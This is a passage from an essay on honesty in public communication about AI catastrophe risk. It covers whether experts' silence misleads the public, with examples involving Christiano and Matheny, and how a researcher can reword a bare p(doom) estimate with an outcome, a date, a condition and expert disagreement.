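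The two sides also had different goals. Soares recalls telling the drafters that a blunter bill would be less likely to pass but would do more for public understanding, though he warns that hindsight may have altered his memory. Later events slightly favour caution as a way to get a law passed. According to a California State Senate press release, Newsom convened a group of experts after the veto to provide the analysis he had asked for. Wiener then proposed SB 53, which made companies' existing voluntary safety commitments mandatory, and it became law in 2025. Its milder terms may have helped, but so may the experts' report and the extra year.

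### When silence misleads

In the 2023 essay that Tyre was answering, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who worked together at the AI company Conjecture, argued that hiding a belief is lying if it predictably leads others to believe something false, whatever the motive. They called doing this to gain influence "lying for personal gain". They wrote that many people in AI safety privately thought a saner world would already have stopped building ever more general AI, but publicly endorsed milder policies.

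Paul Christiano had published many estimates that spring, but critics accused him of "the loudest silence" because he had not called for a halt. He replied that he had never hidden his views and had often said that building AI later and more slowly would reduce the risk, though he thought this would be costly and politically difficult. A colleague objected that accusing people of bad faith makes it almost impossible to continue a discussion.

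Christiano's candour had also given his critics a quote to use. Around the same time, a truck drove around London's Parliament Square playing a video of his remark about a 50 percent chance of doom, with a slogan on the back attacking the safety policies he supported. A director of Control AI, the group that hired the truck, also worked at Conjecture. Christiano's colleague saw the video as an attack on him, while others thought it only used him as an authority on the risk.

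Most people would not call silence a lie. Even a writer in Public Discourse who thinks lying is always wrong defines it as "assertion contrary to one's mind", which excludes silence. A reader replying to Leahy and Alfour on the Effective Altruism Forum also said that people don't ordinarily call silence lying, though he granted that hiding beliefs can be misleading and perhaps dishonest. He added that someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can campaign for $15 because it is more achievable. That is honest as long as she doesn't deny wanting $20.

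Tyre thought that an adviser who doesn't volunteer her fear of an AI takeover is behaving normally for politics, but that she is lying if someone asks about it and she implies that the risk is lower than she believes. Other commenters applied this to Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND. When a senator asked Matheny about the risk from human-like AI and how soon it might matter, he said "I don't know" and turned to policies such as outside audits. Some thought the answer concealed what he believed, though someone who would guess 10 percent if pressed can still truthfully say "I don't know". Others thought that the question was mainly about timing and that his critics were guessing at his real opinion.

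In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, one participant agreed with Leahy and Alfour that people who don't state their beliefs make it harder for others to be honest, but felt that words like "lying" and "cowardice" were wrong. This seems fair, since silence can do harm by misleading listeners without being a lie.

Silence misleads most when listeners expect worried experts to speak. Suppose half of all experts are very worried, and a listener assumes that 90 percent of those would say so in an interview. After an interview in which an expert never mentions the danger, the listener should put the chance that the expert is worried at

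(0.50 × 0.10) / (0.50 × 0.10 + 0.50 × 1) ≈ 9 percent

If only 30 percent of worried experts would in fact speak up, the correct figure is

(0.50 × 0.70) / (0.50 × 0.70 + 0.50 × 1) ≈ 41 percent

Nanda's advice that audiences should assume company researchers are holding back would fix this, but most listeners have never heard it.

Softening a warning is tactful when it changes how the warning feels but leaves the listener with roughly the right idea of what the speaker believes. A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent can say "I think the danger is serious, though many colleagues disagree" and decline to give a figure. If she says "there are some tail risks", she should know that the listener will probably think she means something like 1 percent.

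Whether a researcher owes the public a correction depends on how much people rely on her. An engineer who walks past a bridge he doubts and says nothing doesn't reassure anyone. But if he speaks at its opening and praises the railings while privately giving the bridge a 20 percent chance of collapse, the audience will reasonably assume he thinks it is safe. A well-known safety researcher who discusses her company's progress on a podcast is in a similar position, especially since, as Soares points out, companies use safety research to justify continuing. She owes listeners at least a sentence about the danger, or an admission that she can't speak freely. A junior engineer at an AI company whom no one has asked for an opinion owes the public much less, and might lose much more by speaking.

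### Rewriting a bare estimate

A researcher who gives a number can make it harder to misunderstand. Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, explains that most people take an expert's percentage for a measurement, so "my p(doom) is 20 percent" misleads them. If a financial adviser said a portfolio had a 0.05 percent chance of going bust, the client would be angry to learn that the figure was just a guess, even a sincere one.

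Before rewriting the sentence, the researcher has to decide which question her 20 percent answers. Suppose it is her estimate for the death of most people by 2050 if nobody changes course. She could then say:

> "I would guess there is about a 20 percent chance that AI kills most people by 2050 if companies and governments carry on much as they are now. That is a judgement from my work on AI safety, not a calculation. Experts disagree widely. In a survey of AI researchers, a quarter put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 1 percent or less, and a quarter put it at 25 percent or more. I would lower my figure if we had a reliable way to check what an AI system is trying to do, and raise it if AI started improving itself faster than people could test it."

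The survey figures are the quartiles that Hanania reports. Each part of the statement guards against a particular mistake.

| Part | Wording | Mistake it makes less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | "kills most people" | Reporting a vague "doom" as human extinction |
| Time span | "by 2050" | Guessing a deadline, or miscalculating one from "the next decade" |
| Condition | "if companies and governments carry on" | Reading the figure as a prediction that holds whatever anyone does |
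| Basis | "my guess", "not the result of a calculation" | Taking a personal judgement for a measurement |
| Disagreement | the survey's quartiles | Presenting one person's figure as the view of the field |
| What would change it | checking AI's aims, self-improvement | Treating a later revision as proof that the speaker was making it up |

The whole statement takes about 45 seconds to say, and a reporter will probably use one sentence. The first sentence has to make sense on its own, so it includes the outcome, the date, the condition and the word "guess". Hinton qualified his estimate in a similar way, but in fewer words. According to Harford, Hinton told the BBC that 10 percent was "not unreasonable" and added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

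However a researcher words the sentence, a headline writer can still cut it to "20% chance AI kills most people", and a careless reader can still turn "most people" into "everyone". Journalists can also change a date or mix up two speakers, as they did with Evan Hubinger's post. The Irish Times attributed his estimate to a "whistleblower", though he was still working at Anthropic.

Rewriting the statement to add caveats won't satisfy anyone who suspects the researcher's motives, and some listeners may take the caveats for evasion. If she publishes the full statement under her own name before an interview, careful reporters can check their quotations against it, and she can point to it when others misreport her.
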